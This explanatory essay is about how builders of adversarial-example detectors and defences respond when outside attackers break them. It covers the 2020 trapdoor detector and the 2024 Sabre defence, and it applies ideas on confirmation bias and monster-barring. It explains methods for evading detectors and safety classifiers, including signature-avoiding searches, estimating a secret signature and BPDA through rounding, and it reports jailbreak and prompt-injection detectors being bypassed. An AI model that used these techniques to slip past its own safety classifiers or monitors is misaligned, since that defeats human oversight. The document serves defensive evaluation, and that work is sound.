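# How the builders of an AI detector keep control of its verdict after an independent attacker breaks it

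## What counts as breaking a detector, and who decides

An AI detector labels inputs, outputs or whole models as acceptable or suspect. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, the classifiers that AI companies use to stop dangerous requests to a chatbot, and the tools that researchers use to look for hidden misbehaviour inside a model. A detector's builders normally publish a claim about how well it works. Because builders may be too easily satisfied with their own tests, a separate person or team, the attacker, often tries to show that the claim is false. A break is a demonstration that the detector fails on a case the claim covers.

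Someone then has to decide what the break proved, including whether the claim covered that case and, if the builder repairs the detector, whether the old claim holds for the new version. The accepted answer is the verdict, and builders often have a large part in it. They can rule the attack out of scope, meaning that the claim doesn't apply to that case or adversary. They can repair the detector and claim robustness again, as Sabre's builders did in 2024 over four breaks and three revisions. Or they can add the break to their own paper, as the trapdoor detector's builders did in 2020. Revising a claim is often proper, but builders move the goalposts if they keep the original claim and change what would count as failure after someone has shown a failure. Telling the two apart requires an exact account of what the builder originally claimed.

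### What a detector's figures mean

Most detectors score each case and flag it if the score passes a cut-off. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Loosening the cut-off raises both rates. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong refusals. For detectors that reject inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off.

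The detection rate also depends on where the bad cases came from. A scanner may catch nearly all the malware in an archive but miss a program whose author kept rewriting it until the scanner no longer flagged it. Random testing is a poor way to predict how a scanner will perform against such an author. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for it.

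### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A builder cannot promise safety against an adversary with unlimited powers, who could alter the detector's parameters. Builders therefore state a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can do. The builder of a malware scanner may care only about adversaries who make a malicious program look harmless, and not about those who make a harmless program look malicious. The builder of an image classifier may assume that the adversary can alter a picture only up to a limit, set by a numerical measure of distance between the original and the altered version. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

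This gives builders a limited right to object. If a builder has promised robustness only to changes below a certain size on one measure, an attacker who uses a different measure may have found something worth knowing, but the result "is not a break of the defense", in the words of Carlini and colleagues. But under Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, the builder must assume that the adversary knows how the system works. The builder may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, rules out unrealistic constraints in general, and says that any compelling threat model should at least let the adversary know the model's architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

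Within a fair threat model, the attacker chooses the method. As Carlini (2020) puts it in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, the defender may set a realistic and even rather constrained threat model but "doesn't get to choose the attack". The serious test is an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. A static test, by contrast, replays a fixed collection of old attacks. These suit older defences, and a new defence may stop them for reasons that have little to do with real robustness. For instance, it may confuse the search procedure an attack relies on while leaving just as many harmful inputs to find.

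Researchers working on image classifiers took some years to start routinely testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defences whose authors had tried such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recently published defences, each under the threat model its authors had claimed, and circumvented all thirteen. Many of the original tests were not truly adaptive, commonly because they reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one.

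With language models, much of the field went back to static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model into forbidden behaviour, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, and the attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One of the three was a Google product, and several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The researchers didn't think a stricter cut-off would be an easy fix, because many of the successful inputs looked so ordinary that flagging them would also flag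 a good deal of harmless text.

A builder could dispute these results because the automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might not see in practice, and because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They answer that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a day's work on rented hardware can break it. People also got past the detectors in a public contest, where over 500 participants had only limited feedback. The researchers still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. They also warn that their success rates are not comparable between defences, so the study is more useful as evidence about testing practice than as a ranking. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, likewise reports that most safety benchmarks for AI agents use attacks collected before the evaluation.

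### A claim in five parts

A claim of robustness is definite enough to test once the builder has fixed five things: the version of the detector (D), the inputs covered (X), the adversary's knowledge and access (A), the measure of success (m) and the threshold (t), meaning the level of performance that the builder promises. In symbols, the claim is that

min over all attacks a available to A of m(D, X, a) ≥ t.

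The claim uses the minimum because it concerns the worst that such an adversary can do, so a single attack within the powers of A that brings m below t counts as a break. Proving the inequality true is much harder, because the builders would have to rule out every such attack, including those nobody has thought of. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most evaluators can do is try hard to break the defence and fail.

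Once an attack has brought m below t, the inequality is permanently false. The builder can then replace one of the five parts, but this creates a different inequality.

| Part of the claim | What the builder specifies | Effect of changing it after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Detector version | The model, its settings and its cut-off | The break applies to a version that the builder has withdrawn |
| Inputs covered | For example English text, or Windows programs | The failing cases drop out of the count |
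| Adversary | Knowledge, access, time and money | The attacker turns out to have used forbidden powers |
| Measure | What counts as a catch, at which false positive rate | The same event no longer counts as a failure |
| Threshold | The promised level of performance | A lower result becomes good enough |

Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, but the answer is vague and partly wrong. Whether the detector failed depends on how useful an answer must be to count as a break. If nobody wrote down that standard beforehand, the attacker and the builders can disagree in good faith. Attackers can also misjudge their own results. Many use an automatic grader to determine which attempts succeeded, but the grader is itself a classifier that clever inputs can fool. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand for that reason.

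### An invented example

In this example, with invented numbers, a company announces that its detector catches 95 of 100 dangerous requests. An outside team studies how the detector works, designs an adaptive attack, and rewrites the same 100 requests so that the detector catches only 10. The company could now publish any of three accurate figures.

The company could publish the figure of 95 again by changing which adversary its claim covers. It would say that the claim concerned ordinary users, who do not study the detector, and leave the attack out of the count.

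The company could publish a figure of 90 after retraining the detector on the attacker's rewritten requests and finding that the new version flags 90 of them. This retest changes the detector and, less visibly, the adversary, because it allows only an attack designed for the old version. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack in training and testing is likely to overstate robustness, even if that attack was once the strongest known, because the builder has now tuned the defence against it. A new adaptive attack might bring the figure back to 10 or leave it at 90, and the retest gives almost no information about which. Retraining may also have made the detector stricter with all requests, including harmless ones. If it used to flag 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and now flags 80, its false positive rate is eight times as high, which readers can't tell from the detection rate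 alone.

The company could instead publish 10, the detection rate of the version it announced against an adversary who knows how that version works. This leaves all five parts unchanged, assuming the original announcement covered such an adversary. If the announcement named no adversary, the company and the attacker will probably argue about how a reasonable reader would have understood it.

### Why a separate attacker is only half a remedy

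*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to what one already believes. An outside attacker deals only with the seeking, so the detector's builders can still be biased in how they interpret the attack.

An experiment that Peter Wason devised in 1960 shows how people seek evidence that confirms what they already believe. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and tried to discover the rule by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only triplets that fitted their guess. If the rule was "numbers increasing in size", every answer was yes, and they never found out that their guess was wrong. A builder who tests a detector on the kinds of attack that inspired its design is doing much the same.

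Nickerson also explains why such tests are weak evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a weak attack always fails against a robust detector and fails nine times in ten against a fragile one. Its failure then favours robustness by only about 1.1 to 1. If a strong attack also always fails against a robust detector but fails only one time in twenty against a fragile one, its failure favours robustness by 20 to 1. One way to get this stronger evidence is to give the attack to people who want it to succeed.

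Someone then has to interpret the evidence. According to Nickerson, once people have taken a position, they tend to make defending it their main purpose, even if they were even-handed before, and they are more likely to discredit or explain away information against it. In one study he describes, children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they favoured. He also quotes Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that the mind, faced with contrary instances, "by some distinction sets aside and rejects" them. Ruling that an attack was out of scope is such a distinction, though the ruling may still be correct.

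Applying findings from number puzzles and mock juries to engineers judging an attack on their own product requires some extrapolation. The attacker is not neutral either. Nickerson points out that a person who sets out to disprove someone else's hypothesis already believes it is false, and can be biased towards that belief. An attacker may therefore call something a break when the builder's claim never covered it. Giving the attacker the verdict would still leave it with an interested party.

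### Monster-barring

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the general form of the manoeuvre in mathematics, where one can follow each step exactly. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing the conjecture that for all polyhedra (solids with flat faces), the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then offers a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

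Another pupil, Delta, rejects the counterexample. He says the nested cubes are not a polyhedron but "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample." He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, not a solid, so the class has merely seen two polyhedra, one inside the other. His classmates answer with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one surface and give 3. Delta adds that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge. When they produce a star-shaped solid that gives −6, he redefines "polygon", and when they produce a picture frame that gives 0, he adds a condition about cross-sections. One exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds, which would make the formula true by definition. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring, an "always ad hoc redefinition" of the terms. Lakatos took most of these moves from real mathematicians.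 Ernest de Jonquières rejected both the nested cubes and the picture frame in papers read to the French Academy.

A detector's threat model and list of covered inputs determine which attacks count as breaking it, just as the definition of a polyhedron determines which solids count as counterexamples to a theorem about polyhedra. If the builder revises them to exclude each successful attack, the claim that the detector is robust becomes circular, because it covers only the attacks that fail.

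Delta does have a case. He says his critics are stretching the concept and he is not shrinking it, and builders make the same complaint about attackers who assume powers that no real adversary has. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes monsters as objects that nobody had in mind when the conjecture was proposed, and sometimes that is true. The teacher in the dialogue concedes that a counterexample is an objective criticism only if both sides agree on what the words mean, and that people often settle their definitions only when a counterexample turns up. Lakatos does not condemn every restriction, and he counts "exception-barring", which includes strategic withdrawal to a narrower statement, among the ways of improving a conjecture. A mathematician who says "this holds for convex polyhedra" openly claims less than before, while Delta keeps making his claim about all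 polyhedra.

### Three questions to put to each case

Lakatos's distinction suggests how to examine a dispute over a detector without having to guess what anybody was thinking.

1. Had the builder fixed the changed part in writing before the attack?
2. Did the headline claim shrink along with the scope?
3. Did someone other than the builder attack the revised version?

Dated documents can usually settle whether a detector's builders limited their claim before the break. If the company in the invented example had stated at the outset that its figure applied only to users who knew nothing about the detector, its own terms would have excluded the adaptive attack. Readers could still object that those terms were unrealistic, but they would be criticizing the original claim, not the company's response to the break.

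The second question identifies builders who respect a restriction in the details of a paper but ignore it in the title. This is partly a response to outside pressure. Carlini complains that conferences reject good papers with restricted threat models because reviewers expect a defence to work under every threat model, and he thinks nearly any paper that claims this is wrong. A researcher who honestly narrows the claim in the title may therefore find it harder to get the paper accepted.

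The third applies mainly to repairs. A builder who changes the detector is making a new claim, which the old attack cannot properly test. However good the retest looks, the new version's robustness is unknown until someone other than the builder has attacked it.

The answers describe conduct but do not reveal motives, and the same conduct can have several causes. Nickerson admits that deliberately selecting evidence is hard to distinguish in practice from unwittingly bending it. Incentives can also produce the same behaviour without any bias. Carlini observes that someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to try seriously to break it, since success would leave them with a negative result that nobody will publish. He adds that he does not believe authors set out to do poor evaluations. Authors may also have followed what they took to be good authority. In 2017 Carlini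 and Wagner tested some defences against an adversary who did not know the defence existed, solely to show that the defences failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose clearer and asked others to stop citing the paper to support such a weak test.

Builders often accept that an attack has worked. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and, before submitting their paper, wrote to the builders of each one, offering to share code or examples so that they could check the attacks. In twelve cases the builders acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the thirteenth they did not answer the first message. Outright denial may therefore be uncommon, at least among academics dealing with colleagues who show their code, though a builder who admits in correspondence that an attack works still has to decide what to do about the published claim.

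## The trapdoor detector, 2020: a break added to the builders' own paper

In 2020 a team based mainly at the University of Chicago learned that an outsider had broken its detector. A computer security conference had already accepted the team's paper, but the builders could still revise it before publication. Their earlier preprint survives, so readers can compare their claims before and after the break.

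The detector guards image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them.

### How the detector works

An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign normally uses a search algorithm. The algorithm calculates how far the classifier is from answering "speed limit", changes the pixels slightly to bring it closer, and repeats. In *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) tried to control where such searches end. They planted weaknesses in the classifier, called trapdoors, which a search should find more easily than any natural weakness.

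To plant a trapdoor for "speed limit", the builders choose a faint pattern, such as five small squares of random noise, and blend it into some of the training images at 10% strength. They train the classifier to label any image with that pattern a speed-limit sign and to keep labelling ordinary images correctly. A search for a small change that makes the classifier output "speed limit" should lead towards the pattern, or towards something that has the same effect inside the classifier.

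The builders then record the trapdoor's signature, S. This is the average activation of the neurons just before the classifier's output stage, taken over many images that contain the pattern. When the classifier labels a new image x "speed limit", the detector compares the image's activations, g(x), with the signature:

similarity = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

This measure, cosine similarity, equals 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a cut-off, which the builders set to give the false positive rate they want.

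The builders tested classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six standard attack methods, at a false positive rate of 5%. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point. These figures are all for what the builders call a static adversary, who does not know that the trapdoors exist.

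The builders also defined an "oracle" adversary, who knows the trapdoors and their signatures. They said they would treat the detection rate against this adversary as the lower bound on the detector's effectiveness, so their claim covered informed attackers from the start. The preprint, *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), reports an oracle attack that the builders ran on the traffic-sign classifier. The attack searched for images that the classifier would mislabel and that had low similarity to the signature. The detector still caught 76.59% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and the attack had to alter the images 6.3 times as much. The builders concluded that oracle attackers had "limited effectiveness".

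They also offered a mathematical argument, but it supports less than they claim in the abstract, where they say they prove that trapdoors make attack inputs resemble the trapdoors internally. Their main theorem assumes this resemblance and concludes that an attack input that has it will very probably fool the classifier. They admit in the published paper that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoors. An attacker could therefore break the detector without contradicting the theorem, by finding adversarial examples that do not resemble the trapdoors.

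### Two accounts of the break

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, offered to test the detector after the conference had accepted the builders' paper, and they gave him their code. Carlini reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that he went from first looking at the code to the final break in two and a half hours. He published a recording of the whole session.

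He gives his main results as AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The builders had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against standard attacks.

Carlini first tried the formula that the builders had used in their own oracle attack. The search maximises

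(classification error) − λ × (similarity to the signature),

where λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. He found by trial that 5 was too small for λ, 10 was too large and 8 worked. This attack reduced the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. He writes that he cannot explain why the same formula had failed for the builders. One possible reason is that they were attacking different versions. In the preprint test the detector compared a randomly chosen set of neurons, which the attacker could only approximate, whereas Carlini attacked the baseline version. The builders may also simply have searched less well.

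Carlini's improved attack drops the weighting. While the classifier still labels the image correctly, each step pushes the image towards a wrong label, but only in directions that do not make it more detectable. Once the label is wrong, each step makes the image less like the trapdoor. The search therefore doesn't use up its limited pixel changes on a goal it has already reached. The attack reduced the AUC to 0.02, meaning that in 98 of 100 random pairs the detector rated the harmless image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The attack stayed within the builders' original limit on how far an attacker could alter an image.

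Keeping the signature secret would not have prevented the attack. If trapdoors work as intended, ordinary adversarial examples have activations close to the signature, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging the activations of many such examples. Carlini did this and then ran the same attack with the estimate.

In the published paper, Shan and colleagues describe both attacks and report their own measurements on the digit classifier. The attack using the known signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic detector. To weaken it, they built the signature from a random 5% of the neurons and kept changing the selection, which reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. Planting several trapdoors for each label helped only slightly, but the two measures together reduced the success rate of the attack using the estimated signature to below 40%.

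Carlini's 0% and the builders' 90% are compatible. He measured how many adversarial examples the detector caught, while they measured how many attacks succeeded overall, and an attack can also fail because the search never finds an image that the classifier mislabels. The 40% figure is much less certain. Each point on the builders' graph represents ten attacks on each of five models, so 40% means about 20 successes in 50, and chance alone could easily move it by ten percentage points. Attackers usually deal with a detector's random component by averaging over many random draws at each step of the search, which Tramèr and colleagues list among the standard tools. The builders don't describe doing this, so a better attack might well have succeeded more often.

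The builders call their mitigation results preliminary, say that lack of time limited their work, and leave stronger attacks to future research. Carlini is, if anything, more generous. He writes that they "have mitigated this attack" in the final version, though he did not analyse that version and leaves open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

### What the builders changed in the text

The reviewers had accepted the paper before Carlini made his offer, so the builders could largely decide how prominently to report the break. The table compares Shan and colleagues' preprint with the published version.

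| Part of the paper | Preprint, before the break | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, on standard attacks | Trapdoors allow detection "with high accuracy" | Same wording |
| Abstract, on adaptive attacks | "We also validate trapdoors' robustness" | "We also present significant results measuring trapdoors' robustness" |
| Introduction, on prospects | "success against the strongest known attacks" | Same wording |
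| Section on adaptive attacks | Trapdoors are "robust against evasion techniques" | Carlini's attacks "effectively break the base version" |
| Conclusion | Trapdoors withstand even oracle adversaries | Trapdoors "do have significant vulnerabilities" |

The builders changed the body of the paper substantially but the front only slightly. In the section on adaptive attacks they put Carlini's name in a heading, and to make room for his results they cut two earlier tests that the detector had passed. They could have objected that his attacks used far more computing than is normal in such experiments, in one example 10,000 search steps. In the preprint they had argued that one kind of slow, careful search would eventually require too much computing from an attacker. But in the published version they call the extra computing "quite reasonable for an attacker" and do not count it in the detector's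 favour.

The builders could have raised a second objection, because their threat model gave adversaries no access to the detector itself. But they had also defined an adversary who knew the signature, and they did not use the no-access assumption to exclude that adversary. They accepted the counterexample without changing their definitions, unlike Lakatos's character Delta, who redefined "polyhedron" whenever a counterexample turned up.

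The abstract is harder to defend. The sentence about high accuracy is literally true, because it covers only the attacks it names, and Carlini's are not among them. But the next claim changed only from "validate" to "present significant results measuring", and a reader could easily take significant results about robustness to be good ones. The abstract omits that an informed attacker had defeated the basic detector, which one more clause could have said.

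The inconsistency is plainer in the introduction, where the builders acknowledge that attacks developed with an "external collaborator" weaken trapdoors, then in the next paragraph cite success against the "strongest known attacks" as a reason for optimism. That phrase may have been fair in the preprint, but the published version describes two stronger attacks. The builders also kept the rule that performance against the oracle adversary sets the lower bound. Applied to Carlini's results, that rule would put the basic detector's bound near zero, but they do not restate the bound.

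The builders also mention two tests they cut for space, and refer readers to the preprint for them, but they do not mention the third missing test, the oracle attack that the detector had caught 76.59% of the time. They may have thought that Carlini's version superseded it. But someone who reads only the published paper would not learn that the builders had tried much the same attack and concluded that it was largely harmless, which is useful to know when judging the other tests they designed.

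On the whole, the builders did more to report the break than most critics could ask, though they should have done more to revise the headline claim. Anyone who read to the conclusion would get an accurate picture, but someone comparing detectors by their abstracts would probably count this one as a success.

### Later attacks on trapdoors

The builders' figure of 40% was soon out of date. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, developed his alternating search into a general method and tested it on four detectors. Against the trapdoor detector on pictures of everyday objects, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. The comparable success rate in the builders' original evaluation was 2%. Even when the detector was set so strictly that it rejected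 half of all harmless images, the paper reports a success rate above 99.9% in the text, but 92% or 93% in the table. The attackers sent their results to the builders, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

It is not certain that this broke the amended version. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the detector as ignoring a random sample of neurons, which matches the mitigation, and they call it previously unbroken, which would be odd if they meant the version Carlini had broken the year before. But they do not say what proportion of neurons the detector ignored. The builders got their best results by keeping only 5% and changing the selection unpredictably, so the attackers may have faced a version that was easier to break.

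A year after the trapdoor paper appeared, a second group presented a different attack at the same conference, in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Besides steering images away from the trapdoor's signature, they made an adversarial example's activations resemble those of genuine images with the target label, so that a stop sign disguised as a speed-limit sign would look, inside the classifier, like an ordinary speed-limit sign. In a preparation phase, they also sent the detector trial images, then kept their final images away from the kinds it had flagged. Random selection of neurons should be a weak defense against this method, because a successful example's activations look ordinary as a whole, and so would most samples of them. He and colleagues report that the attack circumvented several configurations and variants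 of the detector. They class it as a black-box attack on the detector, meaning that they relied on its responses to the trial images, not on its inner workings.

The trapdoor idea also had trouble with text. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes an attack on DARCY, a detector that plants trapdoors in language classifiers. The attack keeps revising a short sequence of words until it causes errors without matching any trapdoor's signature. DARCY's failure makes it less likely that the original trouble lay only in the Chicago team's implementation, though it does not count against that team's claim, because DARCY is a separate detector.

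### How unusual the builders' admission was

The Chicago team conceded that Carlini broke its detector in 2020 and that Bryniarski and colleagues broke it again in 2021. The best available comparison is with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. All twelve teams that replied to them accepted the result.

The sample is better than most because the attackers did not pick cases by their outcome. They chose defences that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted, took only one where several relied on the same idea, and reported on every defence they had initially selected. But the sample is small. Even if the twelve builders who replied were a random sample of all builders, and one in five builders would refuse to acknowledge a break, all twelve would still acknowledge it about 7% of the time. The sample was also not random, since the twelve were academics who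 had released their code or would share it on request, and a company with paying customers has more to lose by agreeing that its defence was broken.

Acknowledging an attack is also easier than rewriting a paper. Tramèr and colleagues contacted builders whose papers conferences had already accepted. They record the replies but not whether anyone later corrected a published claim, so their figure doesn't measure how many builders would have added a section on an attacker's results to their own paper, as the Chicago team did.

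## Sabre, 2024: four breaks and three revisions

Sabre is a defence that cleans images before a classifier labels them, not a detector. This report includes it because the full exchange between its builders and its attacker is on record, though mostly in the attacker's words. Alec Diallo, of the University of Edinburgh, and Paul Patras presented Sabre in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences. Unlike the trapdoor team, which included an outsider's break in its own paper, Sabre's builders answered breaks with new versions of the defence.

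*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) describes a system with two stages, as its full title indicates. A filter first removes some of the fine detail where adversarial changes tend to lie, and a neural network then reconstructs the image for the classifier. According to an automatically generated summary of Diallo and Patras's talk, Sabre protects against white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and parameters. Sabre does not flag images, so it has no detection rate. Its builders instead measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them.

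### An impossible figure

One of the builders' test sets was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Researchers who claim robustness on MNIST usually let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. A black pixel can then become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7, and a person can still read the digit. The Sabre paper also graphs accuracy at larger limits, including 0.5.

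An attacker who may change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 can turn every image middle grey, because every brightness between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of that value. All the digits then become the same blank square, and the classifier can only guess. If the ten digits are equally common, it will be right one time in ten, so robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 10%, whatever the defence.

The graph showed a far higher figure. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a blog post by Carlini (2024), puts it at over 60%. His technical paper on the attack, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), gives 92.66%, a value that GPT-4 read off the graph. The difference does not affect the argument, because both readings are at least six times the possible maximum.

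The impossible figure shows that the builders' attacks were too weak to find even a blank square. The same attacks presumably produced the rest of the graph, so all of it is doubtful. But the figure doesn't show that Sabre fails at 0.3. Somebody had to attack Sabre properly to establish that.

The paper's accuracy figures also suggested that its test was flawed. The builders reported 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% on images under attack, and explained that Sabre makes the classifier more accurate by removing noise from its inputs. Even if that is right, an attacker could hold accuracy to 83% by leaving the images alone. As Carlini points out, an attack that leaves accuracy at 94% is therefore weaker than no attack.

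The conference's reviewers could have noticed both problems without running any code. Carlini had made the point about grey images in two earlier papers. He also complains that the year before, the same conference had accepted another defence with a graph for pixel changes of up to 2.5, on a scale that ends at 1. He further complains that Sabre's builders did not follow published guidance on testing. That criticism would be weak on its own, because Carlini and colleagues described the items in their 2019 checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy all of them.

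### Gradient masking

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. With some defences, the gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples. The attack then fails and the defence appears robust, although the images that would fool it are just as close as before. This is called gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken.

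Rounding is a simple way to cause it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so that a brightness of 0.46 becomes 0.5. If the search tries 0.459 or 0.461, the result is still 0.5, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the search. But the attacker can still change what reaches the classifier. Lowering the pixel by 0.02, to 0.44, changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.4, which is five times the change to the pixel.

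Builders can mask gradients by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident in training that they often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the calculated gradients were zero, and standard attacks failed for that reason alone.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on effects of this kind, and introduced a remedy called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attack runs the defence as usual but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, often by treating the step as if it left the image unchanged. This works well for rounding, since a rounded pixel is never far from the original. When a step's true gradient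 is usable, the substitution discards useful information and can mislead the search. Sabre's test code first used BPDA where it harmed the attack, then omitted it where the attack needed it.

### The first two breaks

Carlini had found the first error by March 2024. The builders' test code applied BPDA to Sabre's cleaning stage, so their attack used a poor approximation of the gradient when it could have used the real one. Carlini removed BPDA by editing one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that the builders' own attack then reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

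The builders replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and they released a new version. Carlini did not object to this in principle, because researchers often introduce mistakes when they clean up code for the public. But he objected that the new version went beyond correcting mistakes, because it included a component that rounded pixel values, which the paper never described.

The few lines of code that Carlini reproduces show that this component chose how coarsely to round based on a setting called eps, the usual symbol for the limit on an attacker's changes. When eps was 0.08 or more, it rounded to zero decimal places, so each pixel became 0 or 1. Below 0.08, it rounded to one decimal place. Coarse rounding can help with handwritten digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a black pixel that an attacker has brightened to 0.3 goes back to 0.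 Colour photographs consist mostly of values in between, and rounding those to the nearest tenth leaves an attacker plenty of room to alter the image.

This time the test code calculated gradients through the rounding without BPDA. Carlini again changed one line, adding BPDA at that step, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline. The baseline in the Sabre paper's comparisons is an ordinary classifier with no defence, so by this measure the repaired Sabre appears to have been worse than having no defence.

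### Six weeks without code

Carlini sent the builders this second attack around 25 March. They replied that their repair was incomplete without a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. That is plausible, because rounding can help much less with photographs than with digits. But they did not give him the adjustment, describe it, or say where the paper described it.

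He emailed them six times in six weeks. He also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new. On 6 May he published his attack paper and blog post. The conference went ahead on 20–23 May (IEEE, 2024), with the Sabre talk scheduled for the second day, about two weeks after the first two breaks became public.

Throughout this period, no one else could test the builders' answer to the second break. The builders may have been working on a repair in good faith, but slowly. It is unclear from Carlini's account whether they were, and outsiders could not tell whether the repair worked or even existed yet.

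### The May and June versions

The builders sent new code in the last week of May, after the conference. The paper documents none of the changes, which ran to about 300 lines. Carlini broke this version within days by disabling one line of the defence while his attack searched for images, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again. Images he found this way also fooled the complete defence, so the line had obstructed the search without protecting the classifier, another case of gradient masking. He wrote that he was "tired of this whole saga" and that there was nothing new to learn from the third break.

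In June the builders revised Sabre a third time and removed the rounding, which they had added in response to the first break and then defended. Carlini broke this version too, the fourth system to be called Sabre, and reported the break in the 1 July revision of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

### What the builders said, and where it conflicts

Neither the builders nor the conference appears to have published a separate reply, an erratum or a statement. The Sabre paper is on pages 2901 to 2919 of the proceedings, and its entry in the computer science bibliography dblp shows no correction. The builders' side is known only from what Carlini reports and quotes, and he was a critic of theirs who had become exasperated by May.

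By his account, they gave two explanations for the rounding and then removed it. They said that it was part of the original defence but had been left out of the first code release. They also said that the conference paper did not mention it because space was limited and the rounding was not fundamental to their method.

The first position would be a fair objection on its own, because an attacker who breaks an incomplete copy has not broken the system that the builders tested. But the version without rounding had 0% robust accuracy. If rounding explains the gap between that and the published figures, it was essential to the claim, and the paper should have described it even if it was a small part of the builders' idea. If rounding doesn't explain the gap, Carlini's first result still holds. Removing the rounding in June made matters worse for the builders. If the original Sabre included it,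 the June version was a different system, and its success would not have confirmed the paper's figures either.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* also reports the builders' statement that Sabre was meant only for the attacks in their paper. This may accurately describe what they had tested, but it is very hard to accept as the scope of the claim, since a white-box adversary can choose any attack. If those attacks are the ones Sabre had already survived, the restriction also comes close to Lakatos's monster-barring.

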